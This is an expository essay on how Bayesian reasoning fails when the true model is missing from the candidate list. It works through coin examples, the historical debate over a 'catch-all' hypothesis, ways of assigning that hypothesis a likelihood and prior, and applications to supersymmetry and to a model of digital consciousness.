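# Detecting that every candidate model is wrong: the none-of-the-above hypothesis in Bayesian reasoning

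## What goes wrong when the true model is not on the list

In Bayesian inference, a reasoner (a person or a computer program) assigns probabilities to competing hypotheses and revises them as data come in. A hypothesis's probability before the data is its prior, and its probability afterwards is its posterior. A model here is a hypothesis precise enough to give a probability to every possible set of data. To calculate posteriors, the reasoner needs a candidate list, the finite set of models being compared, which usually includes only a small fraction of the models that could be true.

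Bayes' rule divides belief among the models on the list and has no step for detecting that all of them are wrong. One proposed repair is to add a hypothesis, "none of the above", which philosophers call the catch-all.

### Bayes' rule over a finite list

Take models $M_1,\dots,M_K$ and observed data $y$. The posterior probability of model $M_k$ is

$$P(M_k\mid y)=\frac{P(M_k)\,p(y\mid M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}P(M_j)\,p(y\mid M_j)}.$$

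Here $P(M_k)$ is the prior and $p(y\mid M_k)$ is the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the data actually observed. Some models have adjustable parameters: one might hold only that a coin favours tails, by an unknown amount. For these the rule uses the marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over the model's own prior for its parameters $\theta_k$. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, write it as

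$$p(y\mid M_k)=\int p(y\mid\theta_k,M_k)\,p(\theta_k\mid M_k)\,d\theta_k .$$

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes it as the change that the data make to the prior odds. For example, even prior odds and a Bayes factor of 20 give posterior odds of 20 to 1.

The denominator in Bayes' theorem adds up prior times likelihood over the whole list, and dividing by it makes the posteriors sum to one. Most of the trouble comes from this division, because it lets the data affect the posteriors only through how well the models fit relative to each other. If every likelihood on the list shrinks by a factor of a billion, the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Data that every listed model predicts badly therefore give the same posteriors as data they all predict well, as long as the ratios between the likelihoods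 are the same.

A model missing from the list has, in effect, a prior of zero, so its posterior is also zero, however well it fits the data. The same holds for infinite families of models. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) notes that if the prior puts all its mass on a family, the posterior does too, even when the truth lies at a distance from every member.

Statisticians call it misspecification when no model on the candidate list matches the process that produces the data. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith called a problem M-closed if the true model is on the list and M-open if it is not. They also had a middle case, M-complete. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) uses "M-complete" where a true model exists outside the list and keeps "M-open" for problems in which nobody can write the true model down. Kelly, Warne and colleagues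 (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, use "M-open" for any truth outside the list, and that simpler usage is enough here.

The M-open case, in which the true model is not on the list, occurs "just about always" in real life, according to *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (2018).

### Two wrong models of a coin

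Suppose the candidate list holds two models of a coin. Model A gives heads a probability of 0.2 on each toss, and model B gives it 0.4. The true probability is 0.7. The reasoner starts with even odds between them, tosses the coin 20 times and gets 14 heads.

Neither model has an adjustable parameter, so the Bayes factor is a plain ratio of likelihoods:

$$\frac{p(y\mid B)}{p(y\mid A)}=\left(\frac{0.4}{0.2}\right)^{14}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.8}\right)^{6}=16{,}384\times 0.178\approx 2{,}900 .$$

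Each head doubles the odds on B, and each tail cuts them by a quarter. B ends with a posterior probability of about 0.9997. The starting odds hardly matter, because a reasoner who began at 99 to 1 in favour of A would still finish at about 29 to 1 in favour of B.

B is badly wrong. It predicts about 8 heads in 20 tosses, which is too few, but its only competitor, A, predicts just 4. B therefore ends up with a probability of 0.9997, and a reasoner who trusts it will bet on tails at even money and lose seven bets in ten.

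This sequence of tosses is about 39 times as likely under a coin with a heads probability of 0.7 as under B. No such coin is on the list, so the reasoner never uses this ratio. The next table shows how both ratios change if the tossing continues and the share of heads stays at 70%.

| Tosses | Heads | Odds of B against A | Odds of a 0.7 coin against B, had it been listed at even prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
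| 20 | 14 | 2,900 to 1 | 39 to 1 |
| 50 | 35 | 460 million to 1 | 9,800 to 1 |
| 100 | 70 | 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | 96 million to 1 |

The evidence against B piles up at the same time as the reasoner's confidence in B.

### Convergence on the closest wrong model

The coin is an instance of a general result, and the quantity that governs it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the average log-likelihood per observation that a model loses against the true process. For a true process $P$ with density $p$ and a model with density $m$,

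$$D(P\,\|\,m)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the model matches the truth and positive otherwise. For the coin, in natural logarithms, it is 0.184 per toss for B and 0.583 for A. The logarithm of the Bayes factor for B over A is a sum with one term per toss, and by the law of large numbers the average term converges to the difference between the two divergences, about 0.399. Each toss therefore multiplies the odds on B by about 1.49 on average, and at that rate twenty tosses multiply them by roughly 2,900.

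That argument works even if B is false, as long as B is closer to the truth than A. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that with enough data the posterior stays confined to a set he called the asymptotic carrier. Usually this set contains only the listed hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that for smooth models with a continuous parameter, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred near the wrong value closest to the truth. This distribution narrows as the data grow, much as it would around a true value.

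Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, proved that the posterior also converges for data with complicated dependence over time, under some technical conditions. He found the result through an analogy with natural selection, in which hypotheses are replicators, the posterior is the composition of the population, and likelihood is fitness. A hypothesis gains or loses posterior probability according to its likelihood relative to the rest. Updating alone produces no new hypotheses, so if all the candidates are poor, it can only shift probability among them.

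An infinite list of models can still omit the true one, as Shalizi's worked example shows. The data are zeros and ones in which the ones always come in blocks of even length. The hypotheses are all the binary Markov chains of finite order, meaning models in which the next symbol depends on some fixed number of previous symbols. Every one is wrong, because a block of ones can end only when its length is even, and a block can be longer than the number of symbols any given chain takes into account. Unlike the two-coin list, though, this list contains hypotheses as close to the truth as one likes.

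Berk also warned that the carrier may contain several points, and that the posterior need not settle on one of them. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, illustrate such a tie with a fair coin and two models that give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Both models are equally wrong, and the data contain no real evidence for either. Yet as the tosses accumulate, the posterior probability of one model usually gets close to 1, and chance determines which model that is. After 1,000 tosses the posterior probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in only 27% of data sets, and after a million tosses in fewer than 1%.

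They then move the first model to 0.42, which makes it the better of the two. With unlimited data, the posterior concentrates on it, as the theory requires. But at 1,000 tosses, the worse model gets a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8% of data sets. They write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The claim that the posterior finds the closest model therefore holds only with enough data, and the amount needed can be very large when the models err in opposite directions.

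### The same pattern in working science

Yang and Zhu studied the problem because of evolutionary trees. The first Bayesian calculation of such a tree, for five species of great apes, gave the most probable tree a posterior of 0.9999. Posteriors near 100% later became so common that biologists often print only those below 100%. Some of these high posteriors cannot be right, since different assumptions about how sequences evolve can yield conflicting trees from the same data, each with near-certain support. The true tree is on the list in these studies, but each candidate combines a tree with a model of how DNA changes along its branches. If that model is wrong, every candidate is wrong. Yang and Zhu suggest that this may be a major cause of the inflated posteriors.

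Oelrich and colleagues found similar behaviour in economics. Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters had compared nine versions of a model of the macroeconomy, and one had a posterior of 0.99, though they went on working with their base version, which had scored 0.01. Oelrich and colleagues redrew the data 1,000 times by resampling blocks of the original series and recomputed the posteriors. In 35% of the redrawn data sets, one version had a posterior above 0.99, but that version varied among five of the nine. Similarly, a brain-imaging study reported a probability of 1.00 that a sound signal entered through one region, but a noticeable share of the resampled data sets favoured another region just as strongly.

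Instability of this kind doesn't prove that a list is wrong, but Oelrich and colleagues give a reason to connect the two. They show mathematically that in linear regression, the log Bayes factor varies more from sample to sample when the two models approximate the truth in very different ways. Models that are all far from the truth can differ more from each other, so a short list of widely spaced, badly wrong models is the most likely to produce confident but arbitrary conclusions. People tend to write such lists when they understand a problem poorly.

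### Why the stated uncertainty stops matching the error rate

Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, explain that the long-run performance of Bayesian statements is guaranteed when the prior matches the process that generates the parameters and the model of the data is correct. Under those assumptions, about three in ten thousand conclusions held with a posterior of 0.9997 will be false. In the coin example, the second assumption fails because the true model is not on the list. The reasoner has computed the probability of B *given that A or B is true*. Over repeated runs of 20 tosses with this coin, nearly every run ends with great confidence in B, even though B is false.

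In a subtler example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the reasoner estimates an average correctly but misjudges the uncertainty. The model assumes measurements with a variance of 1, while the true variance is $\sigma^2$. From $n$ measurements the reasoner forms a 95% credible interval, a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Its half-width is $1.96/\sqrt{n}$, but an interval that contained the true average 95% of the time would need a half-width of $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If $\sigma$ is 2, the reasoner's interval is half as wide as it should be and contains the true average about 67% of the time. If $\sigma$ is 10, it does so about 16% of the time. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the interval is too wide.

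Sample size appears in both half-widths and cancels in their ratio, so collecting more measurements does not fix the problem. Jewson (2026) makes the general point in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a badly chosen prior loses its influence as data accumulate, whereas the effect of a wrong model generally remains. Tempered posteriors weaken the likelihood by raising it to a power below one, which slows the concentration but adds no hypothesis to the list.

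Even when every listed hypothesis is wrong, Bayes' rule limits how much worse the reasoner can predict than any of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, treats the hypotheses as experts whom the reasoner trusts to varying degrees. The reasoner's total predictive loss, measured in log-likelihood, can exceed any expert's by at most the logarithm of one over that expert's prior. With even priors on two coin models, the excess over B is at most log 2, about 0.69, however many tosses follow. But this bound is relative to the listed models. The reasoner predicts almost as well as B and still loses 0.184 per toss against the truth. The essay uses the term realizability for the assumption that the true environment has some prior probability. Without realizability, probabilities may be uncalibrated and estimates of hidden quantities may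 be poor. A reasoner smaller than its environment can't secure realizability by trying harder, because it can't hold an exact model of that environment.

A posterior can grow more concentrated on the best-fitting model as data accumulate, even when that model fails to explain them, but scientists don't usually reason this way. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from physics. The standard theory of particle physics, it says, fails to predict the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, and measured rates of cosmic expansion disagree with predicted ones. More such data would not make physicists surer of the best-fitting version of a theory that fails to account for them. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) attributes the difference to the idealised Bayesian agent's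 certainty that some hypothesis on its list is exactly true, which the scientist using the method has never believed.

### Two ways to notice

Small likelihoods alone don't show the reasoner that every listed model is wrong. Under B, the observed sequence of 20 tosses has a probability of about 1 in 8 million. But under a fair coin, every sequence of 20 tosses has a probability of about 1 in a million, and even under the true coin, this one has a probability of only 1 in 200,000. A likelihood means little without another to compare it with, and the reasoner can compare the listed models only with each other.

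Comparing candidate models only with each other can strongly favor one even when an outside standard shows that all of them are poor. *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities* (2016) scores models by their estimated distance from a flexible reference model. In one of its simulations, neither of two candidates matched the source of the data. Comparing them with each other gave the fuller model a probability of 1, but the absolute scores of both were close to zero.

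There are two main ways to check whether every model on the list is wrong. The first is to add a none-of-the-above hypothesis to the list, with its own prior and likelihood. Bayes' rule then applies unchanged, and the probability that the original models are all wrong rises and falls with the data like any other. But somebody has to decide what "something else" predicts. The second is to leave the list alone and use a predictive check, which compares the observed data with a model's predictions without specifying a rival model. This avoids inventing predictions for the unknown, but it doesn't give a probability that the list is wrong.

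## What the none-of-the-above state predicts and how much probability it gets

To enter Bayes' rule, a none-of-the-above state needs what every other hypothesis needs: a prior, and a likelihood for whatever data turn up. Call its prior $r$, the probability that the reasoner reserves for the state at the start, and let $q(y)$ be the probability that the state gives to data $y$. The listed models share the remaining $1-r$. If $m(y)$ is their average likelihood, weighted by their prior shares of the list, then after the data the reserved probability is

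$$P(\text{none}\mid y)=\frac{r\,q(y)}{r\,q(y)+(1-r)\,m(y)} .$$

Anyone with the list can calculate $m(y)$. Choosing $r$ takes judgement, as choosing a prior often does. $q(y)$ is harder to specify, because "something else" covers hypotheses that nobody has written down and that make conflicting predictions.

### The missing likelihood

In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted on the Error Statistics blog in *G.A. Barnard*, the statistician George Barnard argued to Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to one only if the list is complete, and that no list of possible explanations ever is. Savage answered that one can complete any list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of a given result under "something else" would be vague, and he thought the probability of "something else" itself was usually very small. Barnard replied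 by asking for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else". Nobody knows it, and a hypothesis that gives no probabilities for data is useless in Bayes' rule.

Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, called this a red herring. He held that a posterior is conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses suggested so far, and that if somebody has a new idea tomorrow, the statistician adds it. Maurice Bartlett objected that the new idea would then have a prior of zero one day and a positive prior the next. Lindley replied that its prior had never been zero, because the unlisted hypotheses had held some small probability ε all along and his posterior described the other 1 − ε. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1 and that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance".

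Barnard also complained that probabilities conditional on different lists are hard to compare. Suppose a statistician considers one set of alternatives for a penny and finds a probability of one third that it is fair, then considers a different set for another penny and gets one third again. Lindley would have taken bets at 2 to 1 in both cases. Barnard said that this makes sense only for someone who knows that the condition is true. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which is off if the condition fails. Barnard agreed that one could make such a bet but said that the aim of inference was different. Egon Pearson remarked that people know at the start that their probabilities are conditional but forget it when they reach the answer.

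Barnard had the stronger argument about detecting a bad list. Lindley's posterior is coherent, but it is conditional on the list being right, so it can't show that the list is wrong. Savage's extra entry could show this if somebody supplied the missing number.

### Leaving the likelihood undefined

The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed the extra entry in 1970 and called it the catch-all. According to Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, he argued from the record of science. Hypotheses that serious scientists advance do sometimes succeed, so each deserves more than a negligible prior. But science is difficult, and often nobody had yet thought of the theory that eventually won. The explicit theories should therefore get fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, report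 that Shimony advised against giving the catch-all any numerical weight. Both reports can be right if "fairly high" was a qualitative judgement, but the formula above requires a number.

The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon thought the catch-all hypothesis's prior was manageable but saw no hope of working out its likelihood. In *The Appraisal of Theories* (1990), he describes the catch-all as the disjunction of all the hypotheses that nobody has yet conceived. Working out how probable it makes a piece of evidence would mean predicting the future history of science. Some of these hypotheses surely entail the evidence and so have a likelihood of 1, but that doesn't give a likelihood for the whole collection.

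Salmon's way out was to stop asking for the probability of any single theory. For two listed theories $T_1$ and $T_2$ and evidence $E$, he divides one posterior by the other:

$$\frac{P(T_1\mid E)}{P(T_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(T_1)\,P(E\mid T_1)}{P(T_2)\,P(E\mid T_2)} .$$

The catch-all appears only in the denominator that both posteriors share, so it cancels in their ratio. Salmon accepted that the result is purely comparative. He thought this suited science, because scientists rarely give up a theory until they have a rival to replace it.

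One of Salmon's own examples shows what a ratio of two theories can omit. Galileo saw Venus pass through a full set of phases, which had a probability of 1 under Copernicus's system and 0 under Ptolemy's, so this observation settles a comparison of those two. But astronomers had also failed to see the stars shift over the year, as they should if the earth moves, and Copernicans could explain this only by supposing that the stars were implausibly far away. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles a stationary earth, gave both observations a probability of 1. Salmon considers it clearly the best theory available until Newton, but the ratio of Copernicus to Ptolemy leaves it out.

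The ratio does worse in the case of light, because no third theory was available. In the 1830s David Brewster studied how a gas absorbs light of one precise colour and lets through light of almost the same colour. Neither the wave theory nor the particle theory could explain this. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all "was looking very strong at this point". His rule couldn't show this, because evidence that both theories make equally improbable doesn't change their ratio.

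Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the catch-all in the calculation but leave its prior and likelihood as unspecified symbols. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes in a restaurant. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. After all five tests come back positive, the careless kitchen is more than three million times as probable as the careful one, whatever the catch-all's prior and likelihood are.

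The probability that the kitchen is careless depends on how well the unlisted explanation predicts the five positives. Suppose the inspector had reserved 10% for "something else" and split the rest evenly. The careless kitchen ends up with a probability of 0.14% if the unlisted explanation made five positives certain, as contaminated test strips would, and almost 100% if it ruled them out. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this dependence, and say that the beliefs their framework yields are conditional on the truth being on the list. They add that the inspector can still see that both likelihoods are tiny, which may be enough to prompt a search for a new hypothesis. But small likelihoods are a poor guide by themselves, as the coin tosses showed. A reasoner who wants to use the reserved probability to detect that the whole list is wrong has to give $q(y)$ a value.

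### A noise model

The simplest value comes from assuming that the data have no pattern if every listed model is wrong. For $n$ tosses of a coin, this noise model gives every sequence the same probability, $2^{-n}$. It is the distribution with the highest entropy, the one that spreads probability as evenly as possible. It needs no estimation and takes almost no computation. At least one working agent, a program that plans drilling, uses a model of this type.

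In the earlier coin example, the list contained model A, with a heads probability of 0.2, and model B, with 0.4, while the true value was 0.7. After 14 heads in 20 tosses, the noise model is 7.6 times as likely as B. The noise model is also wrong, but it only has to be less wrong than every model on the list.

The noise model fails as a none-of-the-above hypothesis when the listed models are wrong but still predict better than chance. Suppose the true heads probability is 0.3, so neither A nor B is correct. After 30 heads in 100 tosses, B is about 430 times as likely as the noise model, and its lead will keep growing. The same happens for any true value below about 0.45. The probability reserved for none of the above then falls towards zero even though every listed model is wrong. A noise model tests only whether the list has any predictive value, which is a much weaker requirement than being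 right.

For measurements on a continuous scale, the analyst also has to choose the range of the noise. Doubling the range halves the probability density of every observation. Over 20 observations, that divides the state's likelihood by about a million, so a careless choice of range can decide the result before any data arrive.

### An average over many hypotheses

A less pessimistic assumption is that the data follow some rule of a familiar kind with unknown details. For the coin, the state can average over every possible bias from 0 to 1, giving them equal weight. A sequence with $k$ heads in $n$ tosses then has the probability

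$$q(y)=\int_0^1\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta=\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}} .$$

Averaging over the biases makes all $n+1$ possible numbers of heads, from 0 to $n$, equally probable. The probability of $k$ heads is then divided equally among the $\binom{n}{k}$ sequences with that many heads. Strictly, the state should leave out the biases 0.2 and 0.4, which are on the list, but removing two points from a continuous range doesn't change the integral.

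For 14 heads in 20 tosses, the formula gives a probability of 1 in 813,960, which is 9.8 times the probability under B. The table compares both versions of the state with B as tossing continues and 70% of tosses land heads. The last column gives the odds that a coin with the true bias would have had against B.

| Tosses | Heads | Noise model against B | Average over all biases against B | True bias against B |
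|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 7.6 to 1 | 9.8 to 1 | 39 to 1 |
| 50 | 35 | 160 to 1 | 1,600 to 1 | 9,800 to 1 |
| 100 | 70 | 26,000 to 1 | 11 million to 1 | 96 million to 1 |

The average always gives the data less probability than the true bias does, because it put most of its weight on biases that turned out to be wrong. After 100 tosses it is behind by a factor of about 9. This penalty grows roughly with the square root of the number of tosses, while the evidence against B grows exponentially, so the average eventually pulls ahead whenever some fixed bias other than A's or B's is correct. This can take many tosses if the true bias is close to one of the listed ones. With 30% heads, the average is only level with B after 100 tosses, but by 1,000 tosses it is ahead by more than 80 million to 1.

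When B is true, the same penalty rightly counts against the state. A result of 8 heads in 20 tosses is 3.8 times as probable under B as under the average, and 40 heads in 100 is 8.2 times as probable. The state loses probability slowly to a correct model because its predictions can come close to that model's.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had used the same average for a list with only one hypothesis, a universal law such as "all ravens are black", as *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains. The law and its negation each start with a probability of 1/2, and under the negation every proportion of black ravens is equally probable. After $n$ ravens, all black, the law has a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$. The negation, which serves as the none-of-the-above state, falls to 1/12 after 10 ravens and to 1/102 after 100. The probability that the next raven is an exception is even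 lower, 1/144 after 10 and about 1/10,400 after 100, because a false law can still hold in most cases. A reasoner can therefore have good reason to doubt a list and still expect its next prediction to be correct.

One weakness of the average is that "equal weight" depends on how one describes the problem. A reasoner who spreads probability evenly over the chance of two heads in a row, instead of the chance of one head, puts more weight on high biases. The state's lead over B after 14 heads in 20 then becomes 13 to 1 instead of 9.8 to 1. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) lists this dependence among the standard objections to uniform priors. It also lists the objection that a uniform prior gives zero probability to any exact value, such as a heads probability of exactly 1, so no run of heads can confirm that the coin always lands heads.

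The second problem affects the state's likelihood too. For 20 heads in a row, the uniform average gives a probability of 1/21. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) considers a prior that puts half the weight on "always heads" and half on the uniform average. The probability of $n$ heads in a row then becomes $\tfrac12\cdot\frac{n+2}{n+1}$, or about 0.52 for 20 heads, which is 11 times as high. The state therefore detects a pattern much sooner if it gives that pattern its own prior weight.

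The average over biases doesn't account for some patterns at all, such as a coin that alternates strictly between heads and tails. After 100 tosses, exactly half are heads, so B and the average give the sequence almost the same probability. The probability of the none-of-the-above state therefore barely changes, even though the data are plainly unlike the tosses of any coin. Wenmackers and Romeijn note that the real catch-all is larger than the family of all biases, because it should let the reasoner question whether the tosses are independent and the bias fixed.

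A universal predictor averages over every hypothesis that a computer program can express, roughly halving a program's weight with each extra bit of length. If a program of 30 bits generates the alternating sequence, the universal predictor gives that sequence a probability of at least $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion, however long the sequence runs. The probability under Model B falls by slightly more than half with each toss, so the universal predictor's probability is higher after about 30 tosses and roughly $10^{22}$ times as high after 100. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* presents this prior as the natural extension of giving a universal law some weight of its own.

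No computer can calculate the universal predictor. Any workable approximation considers only some of the programs, so it is still an incomplete list, although a much longer one. The choice of programming language also affects the weights, which can matter a lot when there is little data. The universal predictor also includes programs for A and B, so the none-of-the-above state contains a copy of each. If B is correct, the state's probability never falls below a fixed fraction of B's, unless the reasoner first removes the listed models from the mixture.

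### A set of distributions

Each of these proposals replaces ignorance with one definite distribution, and a critic in Barnard's position can ask why we should use that one. The alternative is to keep a set of distributions. To update the set, *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning* applies Bayes' theorem to every distribution except those under which the observation was impossible, and reports all the resulting posteriors, so the answer is a range.

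The width of the range depends on the set. Suppose the reasoner reserves 10% for the none-of-the-above state, divides the rest evenly between A and B, and sees 14 heads in 20 tosses. The next table shows the probability of the none-of-the-above state after the tosses, for several versions of that state.

| What the state predicts | Reserved probability after 14 heads in 20 |
|---|---|
| Noise | 63% |
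| Uniform average over all biases | 69% |
| Some single bias between 0.5 and 0.9 | 29% to 90% |
| Some single bias between 0 and 1 | 0% to 90% |
| Any distribution over sequences | 0% to almost 100% |

The last row takes "something else" literally, so the probability of the data can be anywhere from almost 0 to 1. The upper end comes from a hypothesis that Michael Lew describes in a comment on the Barnard exchange, under which the exact sequence observed was certain to happen. The lower end comes from hypotheses that made the sequence nearly impossible. More data don't narrow the range, because the set still contains hypotheses of both kinds after any number of tosses.

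Narrower sets give usable ranges, but the reasoner then has to defend the boundaries, just as they would have to defend a single distribution. A range also doesn't settle which end should matter. In the third row, an alarm set at 50% goes off if the reasoner uses the upper end but not if they use the lower. A set of distributions is most useful for testing how much a conclusion depends on the choice of $q(y)$. In this example, the conclusion after 20 tosses depends a great deal on that choice.

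For most problems the broad average is the best of these choices, if its designer has thought about which patterns to include. It detects errors that a noise model misses, and it can be computed. It misses patterns that its designer didn't include, so Barnard's problem remains for those patterns.

### How much probability to reserve

Savage thought the probability of "something else" was usually very small. Shimony thought it should be fairly high, and Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that a humble reasoner may imagine it as close to 1. The disagreement matters most when data are scarce. With the uniform average and 14 heads in 20, a reserve of 1% rises to 17%, 10% to 69%, and 50% to 95%.

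The easiest rule is to give the none-of-the-above hypothesis the same probability, such as 10%, on every new problem. This assumes that the reasoner's record has no bearing on how complete the next list of candidates will be. That is reasonable for a new kind of problem with no record, but a mechanic who has seen a thousand engines would be ignoring useful evidence.

Such a mechanic can learn from experience by treating each past problem as an observation and its correct answer as a category. The question becomes how likely the next answer is to be one that has never come up before. In 1953, some years before he suggested the conditional bet to Barnard, Good published an estimate that he credited to Alan Turing. If $N_1$ is the number of categories seen exactly once in $n$ observations, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of something new is

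$$\frac{N_1}{n} .$$

The estimate treats the next observation like a past observation removed at random. The chance that the removed observation's category doesn't appear among the remaining ones is exactly $N_1/n$, because this happens only when that observation was the sole member of its category.

Suppose that, of the mechanic's first 10 faults, four came from the battery, three from the alternator, and three from causes seen once each. The estimate is 3/10, so 30% of the probability should go to an unlisted cause. If six causes have been seen only once after 100 faults, the estimate is 6%. The method assumes that faults are independent and that conditions don't change, so a new type of engine invalidates the count. The estimate is also erratic when there are few observations. If every cause has appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, and the reserved probability could never rise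 again.

The Chinese restaurant process gives a smoother rule. Its name comes from a story in which customers enter a restaurant one by one and either join an occupied table or start a new one. Each occupied table attracts the next customer in proportion to the number already sitting there, and a new table attracts the customer with probability

$$\frac{a}{n+a},$$

where $n$ is the number of customers so far and $a$ is a positive number that the reasoner chooses. Tables stand for categories. With $a=1$, the probability of a new category is 1/11, or 9.1%, after 10 observations, and 1/101, or 1.0%, after 100. With $a=5$ it is 33% after 10 and 4.8% after 100.

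| Rule | After 10 problems | After 100 problems | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of 10% | 10% | 10% | The record is irrelevant |
| Good-Turing, with 3 and then 6 causes seen once | 30% | 6% | Past and future cases come from the same source |
| Chinese restaurant process, $a=1$ | 9.1% | 1.0% | Only the number of cases matters, and novelty is rare |
| Chinese restaurant process, $a=5$ | 33% | 4.8% | The same, with novelty more common |

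The restaurant rule never gives a probability of zero, which is an advantage over Good-Turing, but it doesn't account for how varied the past cases were. It gives the same 1.0% to a mechanic who has seen 100 faults with 100 different causes as to one who has seen 100 flat batteries, although the first has more reason to expect a new cause. A variant called the Pitman-Yor process corrects this by adding a term for the number of categories $K$ seen so far, which makes the probability $(a+dK)/(n+a)$, with $d$ between 0 and 1. With $a=1$ and $d=0.5$, the probability is 50% for the mechanic who has seen 100 different causes and 1.5% for the one who has seen 100 flat batteries.

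Both counting methods need somebody to find out the true answer in past cases. If a mechanic attributes every puzzling fault to the nearest familiar cause, he will never record a new cause, and the estimate will fall towards zero however often new causes occur. The methods also count problems, not the data within each problem, so a hundred tosses of one coin count as one problem. Applying $1/(n+1)$ to the tosses would cut the reserve to 1% merely because time had passed, even though the odds against B reach millions to one over the same 100 tosses.

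### Two applied models

Most scientific disputes have no long series of similar problems in which to count how often every candidate model was wrong, so people who build models with a none-of-the-above state have to choose its probability by argument. Two recent models use different probabilities for it.

In *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, Dawid and Wells (2024) ask how strongly physicists should have believed in supersymmetry before and after the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) failed to find it. In supersymmetry, every known particle has a heavier partner. One argument for it is that the strengths of three fundamental forces converge almost perfectly at very high energies if supersymmetry is true and the forces have a common origin. Dawid and Wells put the chance of such a convergence without either assumption at about 1 in 1,000.

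Taken alone, that would multiply the odds in favour of supersymmetry with a common origin by 1,000. But there might be another explanation that nobody has thought of. For each main piece of evidence they therefore add a hypothesis that some unknown theory explains it. They define this hypothesis by its success in explaining the evidence, so its likelihood for that evidence is 1. This gets around Salmon's difficulty neatly. They leave out all the unconceived theories that would *not* explain the evidence, and the uncertainty moves from the likelihood into the prior. If $u$ is the prior for an unknown explanation, the convergence has a probability under the standard theory of

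$$(1-u)\times 0.001+u\times 1 .$$

To set $u$, they first estimate that about one in 40 theories that look as promising as supersymmetry did at first would turn out to work. They give an unknown explanation the same probability, 2.5%. An optimist about physicists' ability to find the right theories halves this, and a pessimist doubles it.

| | Prior for an unknown explanation | Factor by which the convergence favours supersymmetry with a common origin | Credence in supersymmetry before the LHC | Credence after the LHC |
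|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1.25% | 74 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Neutral | 2.5% | 38 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Pessimist | 5% | 20 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

A small allowance for the unknown cuts the factor from 1,000 to between 20 and 74. The factor can't exceed $1/u$, however extreme the coincidence. Dawid and Wells reach the same conclusion about another argument for supersymmetry, based on nature's apparent fine-tuning. They think it is seldom wise to put the probability of an unknown explanation below 1%. With a probability of at least 1%, it hardly matters whether the tuning is one part in $10^4$ or one in $10^{16}$.

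The last two columns also depend on other differences. The pessimist starts with half the prior for supersymmetry itself, and before the LHC the three disagreed about how much weight fine-tuning deserved. But the optimist and the neutral physicist have the same priors for supersymmetry, and after the LHC the fine-tuning dispute no longer matters, so the gap between 0.61 and 0.54 comes from the choice between 1.25% and 2.5%. Neither number comes from an experiment. The model is useful because it makes the choice explicit, and a reader who thinks 2.5% is too high can change it.

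Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, reserved no probability for a none-of-the-above state. Their model estimates the probability that an animal or an AI system is conscious. It uses 13 "stances", which are theories of consciousness or looser perspectives on it. For each stance, the model starts from a prior of one in six and updates it using expert judgements about up to 206 features of the system. It then takes a weighted average of the results across the stances. They acknowledge that the true account of consciousness may be one that nobody has developed, and they considered adding an "Unknown Theory X", but decided against it because they didn't know what prior to give it or what it would predict.

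That is Barnard's objection again, and it is harder to answer here than in physics. Dawid and Wells could define an unknown theory by the one fact it had to explain. Nobody can directly observe whether a chicken or a chatbot is conscious, so there is no agreed fact that could define an unknown theory of consciousness. Shiller and colleagues also argue that their broader stances already cover some undiscovered theories. For example, someone who suspects that an undiscovered biological property matters can give weight to the stance based on general similarity to living things. They do suggest that Theory X could be generated at random on each run of the model, by picking some features as relevant and drawing the strength of their evidence by chance.

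Adding Theory X to this model would not have helped detect that all 13 stances are wrong. The weights on the stances come from expert opinion or equal division, and the evidence about a chicken or a chatbot doesn't change them, so the weight on X would also stay at its initial value. Leaving X out still affects the results, because the weights on the 13 stances then add up to one, which amounts to setting $r$ to zero.

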